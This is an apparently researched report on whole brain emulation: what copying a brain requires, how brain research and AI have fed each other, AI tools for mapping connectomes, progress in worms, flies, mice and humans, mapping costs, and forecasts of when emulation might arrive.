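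This is a strong argument against copying the connectome alone, but Sandberg and Bostrom considered copying more than that. Their level 5 includes the effects of neuromodulators and their level 6 includes the concentrations of neurotransmitters. Researchers can't record every molecule, so they have to choose what to measure by separating what the brain's computation depends on from incidental biology. Byrnes thinks this requires understanding. For instance, he doubts that modellers can safely ignore information stored in the nuclei of cells, even though he doesn't believe people store most of what they learn there.

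Researchers must choose which molecules to record before they scan a brain, because scanning destroys it and they could not go back to look for another molecule they later found they needed. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that antibody stains can identify four to six kinds of molecule in one round of imaging, and up to 20 over several rounds. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a discussion of a proposed crash programme for emulation, considers labelling many more receptors with combinations of fluorescent colours. It concludes that the plan would most likely fail because researchers could not label enough proteins in the cell membrane.

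They could still learn what matters by trial and error. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest building the most detailed model possible and then simplifying it until its behaviour changes. Zanichelli and colleagues want to collect very thorough data from small animals for a similar reason. Such experiments could show that a mechanism matters without explaining why, which favours copying. However, they would also produce the simplest model that still works, which is probably what an AI developer would most want.

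### Plasticity from milliseconds to weeks

Learning is the hardest test for a copy, because the brain changes at several speeds:

- Within milliseconds, signals arrive at a neuron and change its voltage. If the voltage rises far enough, the neuron fires and passes a signal on. The connections can stay as they are.
- Over hundreds of milliseconds to seconds, a synapse that has just been active may become temporarily stronger or weaker. This is short-term plasticity.
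- Over minutes to hours, patterns of activity can strengthen or weaken synapses for much longer. Neuroscientists call these changes long-term potentiation and long-term depression, and they are important for memory.
- Over days to weeks, neurons grow new synapses and remove old ones, so the wiring map itself changes.

The brain's fastest processes are the best understood. Most current models reproduce them but keep the long-term strengths of the connections between neurons fixed. Such a model might answer a question sensibly, because its connections still contain what the person knew and its electrical activity can briefly hold the question. Once that activity changes, the model retains nothing of the conversation. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that its behaviour would stay plausible for seconds or minutes.

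The slower rules are difficult to discover because microscopes that can show synapses in full detail destroy the tissue, so researchers can't image the same synapse again later to see how it has changed. They can follow neurons in a dish, but those may not behave as they would in a brain. Small errors in the rules could matter, since antidepressants, poor sleep and differences in a single gene all affect learning or emotion. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might therefore start out much like the original person and then gradually change, as someone might on a long course of a drug.

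Researchers could try to measure the rules by brute force, applying an input to each type of neuron in each relevant state and recording what changed. Nobody knows how many measurements would be enough, but the 2026 memo estimates that a million would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion.

Even with this approach, the finished table would contain the brain's learning rules for individual neurons, whether or not anyone understood how those rules together produce intelligence. An AI developer could try the same rules in a different network.

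### Filling the gaps with machine learning

Between copying every mechanism and understanding it there is a middle route. Modellers keep the parts they have measured, such as the wiring, and let a computer find the rest. If r(t) is the recorded activity at time t, w is the measured wiring and θ stands for all the unknown quantities, the computer searches for values of θ that make the total error

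L(θ) = Σ [r(t) − m(t; w, θ)]²

as small as possible, where m is the activity that the model predicts. It runs the model, calculates how a small change in each unknown would affect the error, adjusts them all and repeats.

Very different values of θ may fit the recordings equally well. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that recordings alone often can't show which values are right, and they recommend experiments that switch particular neurons on or off. These rule out models that predict normal activity for the wrong reasons.

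A commenter on Byrnes's essay describes a more radical plan from a group at a workshop on emulation. The group would surround a laboratory mouse with cameras and sensors and train a neural network to make a digital mouse behave like the real one. A second network would then learn to predict the first network's settings from brain scans. In principle this needs no neuroscience, although the commenter expects neuroscience to help in choosing the network's design.

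However, behaviour reveals only part of what is in a brain, as with the language model trained on a diary. A scan might supply the missing memories, but only if the second network had learnt how brain structure corresponds to memories that had not affected any observed behaviour.

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* objects that this kind of training rewards whatever works. It is also much easier to reward a model for being useful than for being human, so training will tend to make the model more capable but little or no more like the person.

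How serious this is depends on what the modellers leave for the computer to find. If they have measured the wiring and only need a few constants for each type of synapse, the result has little room to become alien. If they replace all of long-term plasticity with a general learning program and reward it for solving problems, they haven't copied the part that most shapes future behaviour from anyone. Unfortunately, brain data is scarcest for the slow processes of learning.

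### How the answers affect the order

If a brain can be copied without being understood, one of the main arguments for the narrow-first ordering fails. The people building an emulation would not have to discover the brain's algorithms, and might finish before anyone else discovered them. Spillover would still be possible, because the project would need working models of neurons and their learning rules, which others could use without understanding them.

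If Koene and Byrnes are right that building a brain emulation requires a great deal of understanding, brain-derived AI becomes more likely to come first. But their argument gives more reason to expect emulation to come late than to expect research on it to produce many by-products for AI. Learning how oxytocin cells keep time might delay emulation for years without teaching AI developers anything useful. The by-product argument depends on emulation researchers also having to understand the cortex's algorithms. Byrnes believes they would, but most of his eight examples are about biological complications that an AI developer could ignore.

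The machine-learning route supports the by-product argument most directly, because it could turn an incomplete emulation into a capable AI without anyone understanding either. It also makes emulation and AI harder to tell apart. A program with human wiring and an artificial way of learning might pass for an early emulation in a short test, even if "brain-derived AI" would be a more accurate name.

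## Has brain research fed AI, or has AI fed brain research?

AI developers have borrowed from brain science since the 1940s, but most neuroscience has little to do with emulation. Examples that support the by-product reading of "narrow AI first" have to come from attempts to copy brains, or at least from the wiring maps and detailed neuron models that copying requires. The best-known borrowings came from ordinary neuroscience.

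### What AI took from neuroscience

The artificial neuron is the oldest idea that AI took from brain research. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described a nerve cell as a unit that fires when enough of its inputs are active, and showed that networks of such units could perform logical computations. Zanichelli and colleagues recount that in 1951 Marvin Minsky and Dean Edmonds used vacuum tubes and motorised controls to build a machine that could adjust the connections between its "neurons". Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, another early learning network, followed in 1957.

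Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published a far more realistic model in 1952, with equations for the sodium and potassium currents in a squid's nerve fibre. Emulation researchers still use these equations, which can take more than a thousand arithmetic operations to simulate one neuron for a millisecond. AI developers mostly ignored them and kept the cruder model, which needed less computation and was easier to train. This counts against the by-product argument, because AI has done without much of the detail that an emulation needs.

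Convolutional networks, which dominated image recognition in the 2010s, borrowed part of their design from studies of the visual cortex. In the late 1950s and the 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded single cells in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats while showing them bars of light. What they called simple cells responded to an edge at one angle in one place. Complex cells responded to the same angle over a wider area, as though each combined the outputs of several simple cells. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built a pattern-recognition network with alternating layers modelled on the two cell types, and in 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a related network to read handwritten digits.

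Each unit in such a network takes its input from a small patch of the image, and all the units that search for the same feature share one set of connection strengths. With patches of 5 by 5 pixels, the output at position (i, j) is

y(i, j) = f(Σ w(a, b) · x(i + a, j + b)), with a and b running from 0 to 4,

where x is the brightness of each pixel, w is the shared set of strengths and f is a simple nonlinear function. The network has only 25 strengths to learn for each feature, however large the image. A later layer combines neighbouring outputs, so that moving a digit slightly to one side makes little difference.

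The small patches and the combining of neighbours follow Hubel and Wiesel's findings fairly closely, but the shared strengths don't, because the cortex has no obvious way to copy one synapse's strength to thousands of others. Many neuroscientists also doubt that brains learn by backpropagation, LeCun's training method, which calculates how much each connection contributed to the network's error and adjusts it accordingly. Hubel and Wiesel had no wiring map and were not trying to model any particular cat, but their general description of two types of cell was enough to guide the network's design.

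Other influences of brain research on AI are harder to establish. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Donoso, 2026) includes deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error, among the methods that brain research inspired. The standard example is the system that DeepMind, an AI company, taught to play Atari video games. The system stored its experiences and trained on random samples of them, a technique called experience replay. In 2015 its developers called the technique biologically inspired, since the hippocampus of a sleeping rat replays patterns of activity from the rat's earlier explorations. But Long-Ji Lin had used experience replay in machine learning in 1992, two years before Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton published their well-known recordings from sleeping rats. Engineers may have arrived at a similar solution independently.

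### From learning programs to dopamine

Reinforcement learning also gave neuroscience one of its most influential theories. In temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton set out in 1988, a program keeps an estimate V of how much future reward to expect in each situation. After every step it calculates a prediction error:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward the program has just received, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The program raises V(now) if δ is positive, which means things have gone better than expected, and lowers it if δ is negative.

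Meanwhile, Wolfram Schultz's laboratory was recording dopamine-releasing neurons in monkeys. The cells fired when a monkey unexpectedly received juice. Once the monkey had learned that a signal came before the juice, the cells fired at the signal instead. When the juice didn't arrive, their firing dropped at about the moment it was due. If the juice is worth 1 and γ is set to 1 for simplicity, the equation gives the same pattern.

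| Event | r | V(next) | V(now) | δ | Dopamine neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice arrives without warning | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Fire more |
| Signal appears, after learning | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Fire more |
| Juice arrives as expected | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Little change |
| Expected juice fails to arrive | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | Fire less |

In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague proposed that dopamine neurons signal this prediction error. Some neuroscientists have since offered other explanations of the recordings, but the proposal is still very influential. The idea came from psychology as well as engineering, since Sutton and Andrew Barto had drawn on theories of how animals learn. Ideas evidently moved in both directions between brain research and AI for decades without anyone emulating a brain.

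### How much do language models owe to the brain?

Donoso describes the history of neuroscience and AI as rich and mutually beneficial. In a 2017 review, Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist by training who heads DeepMind, and three colleagues credited neuroscience with inspiring several parts of modern AI, including attention, which language models rely on heavily. For each word, the program calculates how relevant the other available words are and takes a weighted average of the information attached to them. This mechanism is quite unlike a model of a brain circuit. Engineers introduced it in 2014 to help translation software cope with long sentences.

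Asimov Press compares language models with aeroplanes, which fly without copying a bird's feathers or muscles. The neuroscience company Flourish, which is selling an alternative, takes a similar view. According to bb.lv's *Владелец 219-миллиардного состояния Безос создает искусственный мозг* (2026), a Russian-language summary of a Wired report, the company says that the brain originally inspired AI but that neural networks ended up far from real neural activity. Still, the two sides disagree less about how language models work than about whether that early inspiration means AI owes something to brain research.

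The 2026 Effective Altruism Forum essay that calls emulation research harmful by default attributes the lack of transfer so far to how little neuroscientists have been able to emulate. This is reasonable, but it makes the argument hard to test against the past, because any lack of transfer can be blamed on a lack of progress.

Researchers now have complete wiring maps of fruit fly brains, which allow a limited test of the idea that almost any component of an emulation would be valuable. No leading AI company has announced a major advance based on one of these maps. This is only slight evidence against the idea, because the maps are recent and a fly's brain may be of little use to a company that already has a good language model.

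Research on the elephantnose fish comes closer to the risk described in the essay. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes a map of part of the fish's hindbrain, where a circuit resembling the cerebellum learns to predict sensory signals. A team led by Columbia University combined the wiring with other data to build what Januszewski and Jain call the most complete mechanistic model of learning in a vertebrate brain. An AI developer could try the model's learning rule before anyone maps the rest of the fish's brain. Nobody has yet shown that the rule would improve on existing methods.

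### Training networks on brain recordings

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, describes a way to use brain data without a wiring map or a theory of intelligence. *WBE and DRL* credits the idea to an online commentator called starspawn0 and presents brain imitation learning as a middle way between emulation and ordinary deep learning. Researchers might show the same pictures to many people while recording their brain activity. They would then train a network to do its usual task and also to produce internal activity similar to the recordings. In simplified form, training would minimise

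task error + λ × mismatch with the brain recordings,

where λ controls how much the recordings matter.

The network would be trained on many people rather than copy one. Branwen treats each brain as a slightly different version of a general human algorithm, and hopes the network would learn what their brains have in common. Even eye movements could help, because a driver's gaze shows which parts of a scene matter. A brain's response to a photograph of a cat might contain much more information than the label "cat".

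Branwen lists about two dozen early studies of brain imitation, from 2014 to 2019, and was surprised that the methods worked at all. The results were not necessarily the best available on any task, and Branwen suspected that simpler methods with larger amounts of ordinary data would usually do better. Later language models support this view, since their developers relied mainly on larger networks, more text and more computing power. Branwen also thought it plausible that brain imitation could lead to general AI long before emulation did, because it does not require scanning and running an entire brain.

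Recent experiments show that neural networks can learn from brain recordings. In *brain-tuning*, a trained model is trained further to predict people's brain responses. *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (2025) did this with speech models and brain scans of several people who had listened to the same speech. The match between the models and brain activity improved by up to 50%, and the improvement carried over to speech not used in training. Fitting a model reliably to a new person also took only a fifth as much scanning data.

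Those scans used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood flow over several seconds. *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026) found that such training also helps models predict much faster electrical signals, recorded by electrodes on the surface of the brain. This suggests that the models learned something about how brains respond to language, not only patterns specific to the scanner.

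Both experiments measured how well a model predicts a brain, which mainly interests neuroscientists. Earlier work found that brain-tuning improved performance on some tasks that depend on the meaning of speech, but those gains fall far short of a better general-purpose AI. In January 2026, Donoso, who works at a neurotechnology company, still called the approach largely unexplored for high-level mental abilities.

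Donoso proposes training AI models on brain data because what people write and say reveals only part of what their brains do. Brain scans might capture some of the rest, such as the processes behind a person's choice of word. Because brain data is scarce and expensive, Donoso would use it only for a few important steps in training, where developers now rely on people's ratings of answers or on written examples of reasoning. The proposal is theoretical, and Donoso presents no model trained this way.

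Success would show that brain data can improve AI, but it would be poor evidence that emulation research does so. Zanichelli and colleagues give fMRI little space in their report because it can't distinguish individual neurons. Hospitals and psychology departments would still use fMRI scanners if nobody had ever proposed emulating a brain.

### Looking for the brain's algorithms

Flourish plans to build AI from studies of cortical columns, which is closer to the kind of spillover that worries critics of emulation. One founder, Thomas Reardon, led the development of Microsoft's Internet Explorer before training as a neuroscientist, and later ran Meta's work on neural interfaces. The other, Rob Williams, is a former vice-president of Amazon. Deutscher reports that Jeff Bezos provided about a fifth of the company's reported $500 million in funding. According to bb.lv, a short Zoom presentation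 secured the first $50 million from him.

Most public information about the company comes from the Wired report of June 2026. Reardon told the magazine that he wanted to build a synthetic brain that used no more than 50 watts. РБК-Україна's *ChatGPT може стати застарілим*, a Ukrainian summary of the report, says that the company has recruited more than 20 leading specialists and is designing a memory system based on the hippocampus so that models can keep learning after training. The company expects a full counterpart to the human brain to take seven to ten years.

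The same summary mentions research that found that the fruit fly's neural network was ten times as efficient as the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT. It's hard to tell what this means for a commercial product without knowing the task or how efficiency was measured. In June 2026 Flourish acknowledged that it had no results to show.

If the company succeeds, it will show that people can extract something useful from a brain long before they can copy one. But its success would not be spillover from emulation research, because the company set out to build AI.

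An earlier project, MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks), had a similar aim. The research agency of the US intelligence services funded it partly to find ideas in the mouse cortex for improving machine learning. The New York Times (2025) describes how the scientists recorded neurons while a mouse watched videos, then cut a cubic millimetre of its brain into 28,000 slices. They used software trained to trace the cells and charted 523 million connections. They could hardly have made this map without AI. It has been valuable to neuroscientists but hasn't yet led to a widely used AI algorithm.

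### AI as a tool for mapping brains

In early attempts to map dense tissue, tracing one neuron by hand took about 11 hours on average. Flood-filling networks improved automatic tracing by starting from a single point in the images and working outwards to find the rest of the cell. Google's *Improving Connectomics by an Order of Magnitude* (2018) reported that the networks were about ten times as accurate as earlier deep-learning methods. Google Research says that its tools later reduced the cost and effort of proofreading the fruit fly connectome by a factor of 20.

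The software still makes mistakes, mainly splitting one neuron into several pieces or merging parts of different neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that correcting just the nearby branches of one mouse cortical neuron's axon (its output fibre) takes about 40 hours. By 2025 people had fully checked only about 2% of the neurons in the MICrONS map.

PATHFINDER, which Google released in May 2025, is meant to leave fewer mistakes for people to correct. It identifies short segments of neurons and generates many possible ways of joining them. A separate model then checks a larger area to see whether each joined shape is plausible for a neuron. In a test on mouse cortex, its developers found that it made about a tenth as many errors in tracing axons as the best previous method. They calculated that people could proofread up to 84 times as much tissue in the same time. Zanichelli and colleagues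 caution that the test used high-quality images and the gain needs confirming on other data.

Asimov Press gives PATHFINDER's speed as about 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour. At that rate, a mouse brain of about 500 cubic millimetres would take 7.4 million hours, or about 3,700 years of full-time work. Januszewski and Rieger (2026) estimate in *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping* that a 4.4% reduction in errors would save 157 person-years on a mouse brain, which implies a total of around 3,600. The two totals are close, which suggests that the quoted speed is per hour of a human proofreader's time. The 84-fold improvement cuts the work from more than 300,000 years at the old rate, but still leaves far too much for a single laboratory.

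The 4.4% reduction came from generative AI, the kind that produces new images or text. Januszewski and Rieger trained a model called MoGen on 1,795 mouse axons that people had checked. It learned to turn a random cloud of points into the shape of a neuron, and experts could not tell its fragments from real ones. The researchers then added millions of these artificial shapes to PATHFINDER's training data. They got the idea from fields such as language processing and self-driving cars, where synthetic data had already worked.

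Proofreaders' past corrections are useful training data too. *Autoproof* (2025) used them to automate parts of the work on a fruit fly map. The method could achieve 90% of the benefit of one proofreading procedure at a fifth of the cost, and automatically attached 200,000 loose fragments to neurons. *ConnectomeBench2* (Brown, Farkas and colleagues, 2026) assembled more than 716,000 expert decisions about tissue from mice, humans, zebrafish and flies, and used them to train a vision transformer, which adapts the design behind language models to images. The model matched human accuracy at repairing splits and identifying merges, but people still spend years checking and labelling a complete fly brain.

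### Learned models of brain activity

AI also helps researchers model what neurons do. To build the deep network that predicts activity in the mouse visual cortex, Wang and colleagues trained a shared core on data from eight mice, then kept it fixed and retrained only the parts that handled each animal's input and output. This was more accurate than training a separate network from scratch for each mouse. The artificial neurons also responded most strongly to the same angles and positions in an image as the real ones.

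Predicting the activity of a whole brain, even a tiny one, is harder. Google Research has tested forecasting methods on recordings from a larval zebrafish, including some that treat the activity as a three-dimensional video. The methods did better than simple baselines but left plenty of room for improvement. Researchers are mapping the same fish's synapses and hope to use the wiring in later forecasts.

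Brain research also gets much of its equipment from AI. Brain modellers increasingly run their models on graphics processors instead of specialised supercomputers, and use machine-learning software to fit them to recordings. Neuroscientists surveyed for The Transmitter's *The State of Neuroscience* (2025) often named AI and deep learning among the most transformative tools of the previous five years.

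Brain mapping has in turn given commercial AI at least one method. In 2015 Olaf Ronneberger, Philipp Fischer and Thomas Brox designed the U-Net, a network that outlines structures in biomedical images, and tested it partly on electron-microscope images of neurons. Connectomics laboratories adopted it, and developers of AI image generators later did too. But the U-Net is an image-processing method, and its designers did not get it by discovering how the neurons in those images compute.

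The tool reading of "narrow AI first" therefore has direct evidence, since working programs already save emulation researchers a measurable amount of labour. The by-product reading has much less evidence, because few useful AI methods have come from attempts to copy a brain. It could still prove correct if emulation gets further, but for now its supporters have to rely mainly on the argument about incomplete components.

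## How close is human brain emulation, and can it still come before general AI?

Nobody has yet faithfully emulated any brain, even that of a worm with about 300 neurons. Researchers have complete wiring maps of worms and fruit flies, and models based on these maps reproduce a few behaviours. They have mapped well under 1% of a mouse or human brain. The most detailed recent forecast puts the first human emulation in the late 2040s if things go well, whereas OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by 2028. Emulation could still come before general AI, but probably only if AI progress stalled, or governments halted it, for decades.

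### Progress by species

The table gives the position in September 2025, when Zanichelli and colleagues completed their survey.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped in enough detail to show synapses | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | Whole nervous system, several times | About half |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, with tracing errors still being corrected | About 80%, roughly once a second |
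| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Whole brain of a female; brain and nerve cord of a male | Much of the brain, mostly without separating single cells |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, or 0.2% | About 1 million |
| Human | 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% | About 100 with a single probe |

The worm *C. elegans* was the first animal to have a wiring map. White and colleagues published it in 1986 after 15 years of work, much of it spent tracing neurons on printed micrographs with coloured pens. They pieced the map together from several worms.

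BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, is probably the most advanced worm model. It represents 136 neurons in fine detail, with 14 types of ion channel. Its developers checked five of these neurons against electrical recordings and set the properties of the others by grouping similar cells. They connected the network to a simulated body with 96 muscles, and the virtual worm can sense an attractive chemical and zigzag towards it.

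BAAIWorm still lacks more than half of the worm's neurons, most of its behaviours and any ability to learn. Like every other worm model, it also leaves out neuropeptides, of which the worm has more than 300. This may be a serious omission. Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons in the worm's head and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of cells. The signals often differed from what the wiring map predicted, because neurons also release chemicals outside their synapses.

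Nobody can emulate a worm, so critics of emulation often ask why anyone should expect a human emulation. The failure is partly because the worm is unusually hard to record. Its head swings nearly twice its own width every second as it crawls, and Schons writes in the Asimov Press essay that no current algorithm can follow all the shapes its body makes. But the critics have a point, because a complete map of the worm's wiring has been available for almost 40 years and has not been enough.

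Larval zebrafish are easier to record because they are transparent. Researchers from Harvard, Google and the Janelia research campus recorded about 70,000 neurons in one fish for two hours and then imaged the same brain with an electron microscope. The project has cost more than $10 million since 2019. Schons expected the wiring map to be finished in 2026. The map should let modellers compare the structure and activity of nearly a whole vertebrate brain in one individual.

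Zebrafish models so far cover particular circuits. Vishwanathan and colleagues used the wiring of one fish to model about 3,000 neurons that help control the eyes. Their model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons responded to eye position in 20 other fish. Liu and colleagues built a simulated fish, and then a robot, that could hold its position in moving water by sight alone. None of these models covers the whole brain's wiring or its many chemical signals.

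### The fruit fly

The best evidence that researchers can turn a wiring map into a working model comes from the fruit fly. The FlyWire project published a map of a female's brain in 2024, after 33 person-years of proofreading. Shiu and colleagues used it to model more than 127,000 neurons. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses charge and fires if it reaches a threshold. The effect of neuron j on neuron i is

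W × s(j) × n(i, j),

where n is the number of synapses from j to i, s is +1 if j excites other neurons and −1 if it inhibits them, and W is a single number for the whole brain. Shiu and colleagues chose W so that strong activation of the sugar-sensing neurons would drive a feeding neuron at about 80% of its maximum rate. They fitted nothing else, and the model got 91% of 164 experimental predictions right.

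This is impressive for a model with one adjustable number. However, the tests mostly concerned feeding and grooming, whose circuits were already well known. The model's neurons are silent until stimulated, unlike those of a living fly. The model also omits learning, most effects of neuromodulators, and gap junctions, which are direct electrical connections between cells.

Lappalainen and colleagues modelled about 45,000 neurons of the fly's visual system, using the pattern of connections from the wiring map. They used machine learning to fit the unknown properties of each cell type, by training the model to detect movement in film clips. The trained neurons responded to movement in much the same way as the corresponding cells in real flies. The results depended heavily on having the right wiring and knowing which synapses were inhibitory. This is a partial brain emulation that performs a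 narrow task, so it slightly supports the by-product version of the narrow-first ordering. It has little commercial importance, because engineers already have good software for detecting motion.

In 2026 the company Eon Systems connected Shiu's brain model to a simulated body. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* describes a video in which the virtual fly stretches its legs, rubs its front feet together and drinks from a bowl. An Eon co-founder called the system the first embodied whole-brain emulation to produce several behaviours. Shiu now works at Eon, which hopes to emulate a mouse next and eventually a human.

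The demonstration was more an advance in connecting a brain model to a body than in modelling the brain. Shiu's model still lacked learning and neuromodulation. The circuits that move a fly's legs are mostly in the nerve cord, outside the map that Shiu used, so other software had to turn the brain's commands into leg movements. A newer map could help with this. In 2025 Berg and colleagues released the complete wiring of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with about 166,000 neurons from one animal.

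### Mice and humans

A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fruit fly. The largest detailed model of the mouse cortex runs on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic* reports that the model has nearly ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions. But it leaves out most of the mouse's brain, since the cerebellum alone has about 52 million neurons. The Allen Institute supplied the biological details from its databases of cell types and connections. No synapse-level map of a whole mouse cortex exists, so the modellers could not copy the wiring of a particular mouse.

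Recording brain activity is harder to scale up than mapping brain structure. Light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can pick out single cells only to a depth of about 1 to 1.5 millimetres. Zanichelli and colleagues foresee no technology that could record every neuron in a mouse at useful speeds. A mouse emulation will therefore have to predict much of the brain's activity from its structure and chemistry, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

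Most human-scale simulations have tested computers more than theories of the brain. In 2021, Yamazaki and colleagues simulated a cerebellum with 68 billion neurons, connecting the cells according to statistical rules. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China used 14,000 graphics processors to run a model with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain. It ran at 1/120 of real speed, taking about ten hours to simulate about five minutes of brain activity. The researchers estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, but the scan could not show individual cells. They gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the real number.

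### Why neuron count is a poor measure of progress

The Fudan model has as many neurons as a human brain, but nobody would expect it to have a particular person's memories. Each model neuron has adjustable values, such as how quickly it recovers after firing and how strongly it responds to each input. Schons puts the number at hundreds for a simple neuron and often millions for a detailed one. At 10,000 values per neuron, a model of a mouse brain would need about 700 billion values and a model of a human brain about 860 trillion. If researchers have not measured the properties that determine these values, they have to guess, and a larger computer only lets them apply their guesses to more neurons.

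The Blue Brain Project, which spent years modelling part of a rat's cortex, shows how much guesswork a realistic-looking model can contain. Its most significant recent model has 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. The team had no wiring map, so it placed synapses where the branches of simulated neurons came close together, then removed many of them to match measured densities. The model's activity resembled recordings from living animals in several ways. But different combinations of settings can produce similar activity, so the resemblance does not show that the model produces it in the same way as the rat's brain.

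The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem* describes a review led by Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick, which proposes judging a model by how much biological measurement constrains it instead of by how many neurons it contains. This is a better measure, and by it BAAIWorm, with 136 neurons, is arguably closer to an emulation than Fudan's model, with 86 billion.

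The same distinction applies to a large project that Stanford University announced in November 2026. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), researchers plan to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, or about 140 hours each, and train an AI model on it. They will use MRI to see where activity occurs and magnetoencephalography, which detects the brain's magnetic fields, to see when. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes the first of ten planned campaigns, in which volunteers will watch and listen to natural scenes, answer memory questions, and describe what they experienced.

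The Stanford researchers call their goal a digital twin of the human brain. By Zanichelli and colleagues' definitions, it would be a simulation, because neither scanner can show individual neurons or synapses and the model would learn only to match the recordings. The project is closer to the brain imitation learning that Branwen described than to connectomics. If it succeeds, it could improve medical research and perhaps AI, but it would not provide the wiring map that an emulation needs.

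### What a wiring map costs

Mapping has become much cheaper. The first worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars, and recent larval zebrafish projects have cost roughly $100 per neuron. Mouse neurons are larger and have more branches, and Asimov Press estimates that proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron, which would come to $70 billion for a whole mouse brain. To map a brain for about $1 billion, the total cost per neuron would have to fall to around $10 for a mouse and one cent for a human.

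In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, published an estimate for a complete map of a mouse brain. Imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years. Proofreading would cost $7 billion to $21 billion more, and the whole project could take 17 years. Schons now thinks about $100 million and five years might be enough, which would cut the cost by a factor of roughly 70 to 200.

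Most of the saving would come from proofreading, partly through Google's PATHFINDER. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, labels each neuron with its own combination of proteins so that software can recognise separated pieces of the same cell. In a small volume of mouse hippocampus, this made automatic tracing eight times as accurate as a single-colour method. The labels work with expansion microscopy, which enlarges brain tissue by soaking it in a gel that swells. Ordinary light microscopes can then show details that once required an electron microscope.

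No one has used these methods together on a whole mouse brain, so no one has yet achieved the proposed price of $100 million. Elsewhere in the same essay, Schons puts the cost of the first mouse map in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Existing projects are much smaller. A programme that the US National Institutes of Health began in 2023 aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to build the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. Changes in the agency's funding priorities seem to have affected one of its main projects in early 2025, although the technical work appears to be continuing.

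Schons estimates the cost of mapping a human brain by multiplying the mouse estimate by 1,000, which gives about $100 billion for the first map and tens of billions for each later one.

### From microscope speed to microscope-years

The size of the scanning problem can be worked out from the speed of a single microscope. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, a cubic millimetre of brain contains 10¹⁵ voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels. A mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres therefore contains 5 × 10¹⁷. A fast electron microscope images up to 200 million voxels per second, so one machine would need

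5 × 10¹⁷ ÷ (2 × 10⁸) = 2.5 × 10⁹ seconds,

or about 80 years. Twenty machines could do the work in four. A human brain is about 2,400 times as large and would need about 190,000 microscope-years. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* puts the cost of this at around $100 billion.

The same memo includes a similar calculation for expansion microscopy. One method, LICONN, imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours. The ExA-SPIM microscope records voxels about 56 times as fast.

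| Method | Cubic millimetres per microscope per year | Microscope-years for a mouse | Microscope-years for a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy | 6.3 | 80 | 190,000 |
| Expansion microscopy with existing LICONN optics | 1.3 | 370 | 900,000 |
| Expansion microscopy at the speed of ExA-SPIM | 75 | 7 | 16,000 |

The last row describes an instrument that nobody has built, with the speed of ExA-SPIM and the resolution of LICONN. ExA-SPIM's published resolution is about 250 nanometres, far too coarse to trace the finest branches, while LICONN's is about 20. If engineers could combine the two, 16,000 microscopes could scan a human brain in a year. The memo estimates that this would take $1 billion to $2 billion in microscope components and 1,000 to 2,000 people to process the tissue. A large factory needs similar resources, and a rich government or company could provide them. Extra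 rounds of staining would raise the cost proportionally, because each round requires imaging the tissue again.

Scanning is therefore expensive but doesn't appear to require new physics. But it would be a poor investment until modellers knew which molecules to record. The memo recommends completing at least one mouse brain, and possibly many, before trying a human one.

### Forecasts of the arrival date

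The best-known early forecast came from a computer model. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, generated 100,000 random scenarios from the following inputs:

- The necessary level of detail is usually close to that of detailed electrical models of neurons.
- The project can spend between $1 million and $1 billion on computing.
- Computing becomes cheaper along curves fitted to past prices, which eventually level off.
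- Serious work on scanning a whole brain begins at some point within 30 years and typically takes another ten.
- Work on turning scans into models begins at the same time, but its duration is much less certain.

Emulation arrives in each scenario when the last of the three requirements is ready:

T = max(T for computing, T for scanning, T for neuroscience).

The median date was 2064. Half of the dates were between 2053 and 2080, and only 2.4% were before 2040. When Sandberg used a different record of computing prices, the median moved to 2059 and the chance of emulation before 2040 rose to 10%.

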